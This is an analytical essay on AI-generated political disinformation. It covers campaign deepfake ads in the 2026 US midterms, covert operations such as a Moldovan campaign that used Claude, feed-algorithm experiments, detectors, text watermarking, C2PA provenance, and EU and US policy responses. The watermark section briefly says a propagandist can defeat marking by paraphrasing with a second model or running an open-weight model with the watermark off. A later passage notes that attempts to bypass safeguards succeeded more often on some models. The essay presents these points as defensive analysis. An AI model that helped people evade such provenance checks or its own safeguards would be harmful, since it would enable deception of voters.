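By the November 2026 US midterms, AI-made political content was common, and campaigns themselves were producing it. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project said its count was almost certainly low. Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reported that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes. One showed Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing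 at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11."

The $137 million comes to about $620,000 per ad. AI had made the videos nearly free to produce, so most of that money presumably bought airtime. The earlier labour calculation did not include this cost of reaching an audience.

The ads do not seem to have worked well. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans had suffered heavy losses and that their strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. The ads may still have had an effect, because Republicans might have lost by more without them. A proper test would show the ads in some randomly chosen districts and not in others.

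Covert foreign campaigns have a similar record. According to Anthropic, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025 to turn local news into Russian-language articles and spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Sandu's party kept its majority, but again, the result does not measure how many votes the campaign changed.

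### Do the feeds spread it?

Voorhees, the reviewer of *The New Fire*, blamed AI-driven platforms for the spread of false content. The most direct test since then of ranking's effect on live platforms is *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the normal ranked feed. Their political attitudes did not change detectably.

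That result contradicts the simple version of the claim. A ranking system can promote false content, but it can also demote sources known for spreading it, and a chronological feed does neither. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ranked feed may have contained less of it than usual. The finding therefore applies to Facebook's ranking in late 2020, and a platform with different rules could produce the opposite result.

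Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found a way to run experiments on social media feeds without a platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, November 2025), they asked 1,256 users of X to install a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension intercepted each user's feed and used a language model to score political posts for hostility to the other party and contempt for democratic norms. It then moved the hostile posts down for some users and up for others, and left a control group's feeds unchanged.

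After ten days, users who had seen fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who had seen more felt about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compared this to roughly three years of ordinary change in American opinion. The effect was small, but it appeared quickly and came from changing only the order of posts. Hostile posts can be true, however, so the result is not direct evidence about disinformation.

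A third experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or a ranked feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the ranking on moved users' opinions on some issues in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following afterwards. If so, short experiments that switch the ranking off will miss part of its influence. Together the three studies show that ranking can change what people see and sometimes what they think, but not that it generally favours falsehood.

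### Was the alarm exaggerated?

Sceptics of the warnings think that demand and distribution, rather than supply, limit the effect of disinformation. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), argued that false content was already plentiful and that most people consume little of it. The minority who want it can find as much as they like, so most of any additional supply would go unread. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation, but that an operator without credible distribution is "going to struggle getting it across".

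Most of the 2026 cases support his view, but the Iranian bylines are an exception. The model's fluent English got those articles past editors, so better writing also led to wider distribution. A propagandist who can pass for a freelance journalist can reach a newspaper's readers without building his own audience. Something similar may happen with search engines and chatbots. The French agency designed its articles to raise its sites' standing in search results, and according to a survey cited by Xinhua, about two in five American voters had already received election information through an AI search summary. When someone reads a false claim in such a summary, investigators have no like or share to count.

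Those who defend the alarm also worry about slow damage to trust. A campaign could fail to convince people of any particular story and still leave them less sure that anything they read is genuine. This is plausible but hard to test, because trust in the news was falling in many countries long before language models, and the decline has many other causes. The experiments on the liar's dividend found no general loss of trust in the media after false denials, but they tested brief exposure rather than the years of exposure behind this worry.

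Some operations surely remain undiscovered, and the last argument is that these are the most effective ones. Several known operations came to light through carelessness, such as asking an American chatbot to write up a covert Russian campaign, and the United States has since closed government bodies that used to look for others. But an operation has to reach a great many people to move a national election, and people notice content that is everywhere. It can more easily hide who made the content, and voters could then mistake a foreign government's campaign for the opinion of their neighbours.

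## The proposed responses and what became of them

### What the book and CSET advised

*The New Fire* gives only general advice on disinformation. Buchanan and Imbrie ask democracies to agree on norms for AI that guard against bias and preserve civil liberties, which rules out fighting propaganda with censorship as autocracies do. Ringquist's military reading is more practical and treats the book as a case for alliances and detection software. Voorhees mentions proposals to change American education and immigration, but objects that people have tried such changes before. More AI researchers might help a country compete with China, but they would do little about a fake recording released two days before a vote. Imbrie later suggested media literacy and provenance labels, which address the problem more directly.

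CSET's reports are more specific. The 2021 report on GPT-3 advised defenders to target the fake accounts and other infrastructure that spread propaganda rather than try to work out who or what wrote it, because GPT-3's writing blends in so well with human writing. Fake accounts leave other traces, such as registration in batches, shared internet addresses and simultaneous posts. They are also harder to replace than text, since a language model can reword a message in seconds but a trusted account may take months to build.

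Buchanan also doubted that companies could keep the technology to themselves. He told Axios that open-source versions of GPT-3 would probably emerge, and Huawei researchers had already built a Chinese-language equivalent that they planned to give away. He was right, and one example is V4-Pro, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026 for anyone to download and use for any purpose. According to *The Last Undefended Perimeter*, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, V4-Pro nearly matches the leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

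A separate report, CSET's *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, proposed common standards for provenance, labels on chatbots, an early-warning system shared with other democracies, and faster exchange of information between platforms. It also called on Congress to build norms discouraging candidates from using AI content generators, but little came of that idea, as the 2026 midterm advertisements show.

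### Detectors, watermarks and signed files

CSET's reason for ignoring authorship has weakened since 2021, because detectors of machine-written text have improved. The detector OpenAI released in January 2023 caught only 26 per cent of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. If machines had written one in ten posts on a platform, people would have written three-quarters of the posts it flagged. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. In 2025, however, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes on passages of medium length or longer.

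CSET's advice still holds, for a different reason. So many honest people now write with AI that machine authorship is poor evidence of propaganda.

Deepfakes are harder to detect. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* describes lip-sync deepfakes, in which software alters a real video so that the speaker's mouth matches a new soundtrack, often in a voice cloned from as little as 30 seconds of speech. A detector trained on many such fakes learns to recognize the traces that particular programs leave, such as small mismatches between lips and sound. A new program leaves different traces, and a platform's compression can erase the ones the detector was trained to find.

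In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested deepfake detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that had circulated online the year before. Freely available detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on it than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts.

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the AI company plants a signal in advance. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into green and red words, then nudges the model towards green ones. Readers notice nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of *T* words with *G* green ones gets the score

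*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the text exceeds chance. Suppose that the nudge makes 70 per cent of the words green. A 200-word article then scores about 5.7, which human writing would almost never reach by accident. A 25-word post scores about 2, and so would roughly one human post in 50. A platform that removed every post with that score would delete a great deal of innocent speech, so this kind of watermark suits articles better than the short posts that fake accounts mostly publish. A propagandist can also have a second model paraphrase the text, or run an open-weight model with the watermark switched off.

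Provenance labels can vouch for genuine material as well as mark synthetic material. The main standard, C2PA, attaches a record to a file of which camera or program made it and how it was edited. The maker's software computes a short code from the file's contents, then signs the code and the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and if the image is changed later, it no longer matches the code. The signature proves who vouched for the file, but not that the scene was genuine. A screenshot doesn't keep the record, and many platforms remove it when they process an upload.

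In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

As President Biden's adviser on AI, Buchanan told the Washington AI Network (2024) that a citizen should be able to see that AI had made something without digging through a file's hidden data. Labels could do more to stop people from dismissing real recordings as fake (the "liar's dividend") than to stop forgery, since a news agency could prove that its recording of a politician was authentic. But if viewers came to expect a label, they might dismiss real footage from a protester whose old phone could not add one.

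### Accounts and fact-checks

The big platforms were removing networks of fake accounts for years before CSET recommended it. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. A platform can report how many accounts it closed, but not how many people would have believed them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that the most visible actions get outsized attention at the expense of slower reforms, such as support for local journalism. Persistent operators also come back. Since 2022, Meta has blocked the accounts and web addresses of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates newspapers' websites, but its operators have kept registering new ones. The removals still hurt the campaign, because a blocked address loses whatever audience it had gathered.

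Fact-checking addresses false claims regardless of who makes them. Meta used to pay outside organisations to check posts in the United States, and it showed posts they rated false to fewer people. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the checkers had been too politically biased, and the American programme ended that April. Its replacement, Community Notes, lets users write corrections, which appear only if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. That rule protects against one-sided notes, but agreement takes time, and a false story may reach most of its readers in the first few hours. Meta also does not rank a post lower for having a note, so the post can keep spreading.

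Carnegie had listed fact-checking and labels among the tactical measures that appeared well researched or effective. Meta therefore gave up one of the better-supported responses, though it kept its rules against networks of fake accounts.

AI companies can act earlier, by banning the operators they catch. In 2024 Buchanan argued that they did this partly because of promises to the White House and partly because it was good for business. A ban interrupts a campaign and gives investigators names and web addresses to pass on, but the operator can open a new account or download a model. The Cipher Brief cites an assessment by the Tennessee AI Advisory Council that attempts to bypass safeguards succeeded much more often on earlier DeepSeek models than on comparable American ones. The propagandist may also lose little by switching, since a free model can be persuasive enough, as Hackenburg's experiments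 showed. Bans probably do most to deter operators with little technical skill.

### Labels by law in Europe

The European Union has gone furthest in turning these ideas into law. Article 50 of its AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system and mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Organisations must disclose the deepfakes they publish, as well as some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

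A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave companies more time for one of these duties. They had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems on the market before 2 August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay did not cover the disclosure of deepfakes. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Nobody has to label material published before the rules began.

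The last deadline passed only days ago, so there is hardly any record of enforcement, but the law has already changed what companies do. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) that by late August Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text, and experts were rejecting claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. A company that sells the same model everywhere may well find it simplest to mark all its output, in which case Americans would get the labels too, even without an American law.

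The duty to label text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. This large exception spares newspapers that use AI to tidy their prose, but its terms also fit a human-machine team, and a fake news site with a named editor could try to claim it. A covert operator will not label his own work whatever the law requires, so the useful part of Article 50 is the marking done inside the model before he gets the text. Kovalchuk, in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (2026), accepts that the rules can improve accountability but says they cannot by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies, which include internal divisions as well as foreign interference.

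### Deepfakes in American courts

More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes. Some ban deceptive deepfakes close to a vote, and others require a label. Congress has passed no equivalent, and its main deepfake statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers intimate images.

The state laws have fared badly where judges have reached the constitutional question. California passed two in 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement that used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. One law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and the other let people sue those who spread it. Kohls challenged both, and X joined the case against the platform law. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both. He held that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from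 liability for what users post. He also held that the other law, which required parodies to carry a label so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video, violated the First Amendment.

Minnesota makes some election deepfakes a crime. In 2025 a federal appeals court declined, on procedural grounds, to suspend that law. It found that Kohls, as a parodist, was not at risk of prosecution and that a legislator who sued with him had waited too long.

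Judges are wary because American law gives political speech its strongest protection, even when it is false, and because a candidate could use such a law to silence satire. A narrower law, limited to realistic forgeries that a reasonable voter would believe, might survive. It would still do little about foreign operations, because a state court cannot readily punish someone in Tehran or St Petersburg. Leis (2025), in *Addressing the Role of Deepfake Technology in Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections*, proposed requiring platforms to report foreign influence threats and called for federal rules on disclosure and some deceptive content.

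### Washington changes course

Buchanan had an unusual chance to act on the ideas in his own book when Biden made him special adviser on AI in June 2023. That October, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Buchanan recalled that Biden was spurred on partly by seeing a deepfake of himself that he could not tell from the real thing. The order directed the Commerce Department to study ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content, and to issue guidance on them. It also started work on labels for the government's own material, so that citizens could tell an official message from an imitation.

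The order did not require private companies to label anything. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the government had no authority to mandate labels, so the government relied on voluntary commitments, which 15 companies had made by then. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies could still use the technical report that the Commerce Department had published two months earlier, but the White House no longer pressed them to.

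The government soon closed or cut back the bodies that tracked foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, had already closed in December 2024 when Congress let its authority lapse, and the department shut the successor office in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. That month the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects election systems, put staff who had worked on disinformation on leave. Buchanan had said CISA was a better contact for AI companies than the White House, because he did not want the president's staff to decide who was misusing AI. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had combined the agencies' findings.

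Critics had a serious case against these bodies. The First Amendment forbids the government to suppress lawful opinions, and they argued that officials got round it by asking platforms to do so. A platform that depends on the government's goodwill may treat such a request as an order. The Global Engagement Center also funded a group that rated the reliability of news outlets, including American ones, although its task was to counter foreign propaganda. A House committee called the links between researchers and platforms a "censorship-industrial complex", a label that Just Security's *Multiple Threats Converge to Heighten Disinformation Risks to This Year's US Elections* dismisses as spurious. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court did not decide whether the government's pressure on platforms was lawful, because it ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure caused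 the harm they complained of.

Quillette's *Sticking to Reality* makes a more moderate criticism. It accepts that widespread falsehoods threaten national security but compares the people who fight disinformation to warmongers who ignore innocent casualties, and recommends deterrence.

The campaign against people accused of censorship also discouraged research. Alex Stamos, a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which tracked election falsehoods, said the congressional investigation had cost Stanford nearly seven figures in legal fees and helped discourage a study of the 2024 election.

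Defenders of the federal bodies reply that only a government can do some of this work. The Cipher Brief lists access to secret intelligence on adversaries' plans, coordination with allies, and the power to act when an operation breaks the law. Its evidence of the threat comes from Sensity AI, a detection company that documented more than a thousand Russian synthetic videos. Some told Ukrainian soldiers that resistance was futile, some were meant to exhaust civilians, and others encouraged Western audiences to doubt the value of supporting Ukraine. Sensity also judged that the campaign was largely succeeding in making genuine evidence open to dispute. The number of videos cannot establish that, and Sensity has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells protection against such videos.

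The Cipher Brief proposes a new body that would identify foreign synthetic content without ruling on what is true. This answers much of the free-speech objection, but the two tasks are hard to separate because foreign operators often amplify things that Americans sincerely believe. Exposing these operators will sometimes embarrass the Americans who agree with them. The new body would need to publish its evidence and leave removals to the platforms.

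Buchanan left government in 2025 and now teaches at Johns Hopkins University. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that of his White House work, he was proudest of the controls on selling advanced chips to China. In May 2026 he and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, published an article in the New York Times that, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), called for tighter chip controls and compulsory safety audits of the most advanced models. Republicans and Democrats can still agree on these subjects, though they no longer agree on disinformation.

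### Can democracies still cooperate?

When Buchanan and Imbrie finished *The New Fire*, they could reasonably expect the United States to lead any joint effort among democracies, and for a time it did. In 2024, Buchanan pointed to agreements among the G7 and to a UN resolution on AI that all 193 members had accepted. The resolution is weak evidence for the book's idea of democratic norms, however, because China and Russia also accepted it.

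Some governments were already cooperating in practical ways through the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, which analyses hostile campaigns that combine methods such as cyberattacks and propaganda. Its director told GZERO Media (2023) that the centre had grown from nine founding governments to 35 participating countries, all members of the EU or NATO. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the centre and 65 other international bodies. The State Department had already ended agreements with European governments on countering foreign disinformation.

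The allies now disagree about the norm itself. European governments treat rules for platforms as a defence of democracy, while the Trump administration treats many of them as censorship. In December 2025 it barred five Europeans from the United States over their part in what it called the suppression of American speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's platform law.

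A change of government undid much of the American contribution in a little over a year. This is a serious problem for the book's optimism, which depends on democracies keeping to the common rules they have agreed on. Europe can still require American companies to mark what their models produce, because those companies want European customers. It has no similar leverage over American intelligence agencies, and if the United States learns of a Russian operation aimed at a European election, its allies now have fewer channels for hearing about it.
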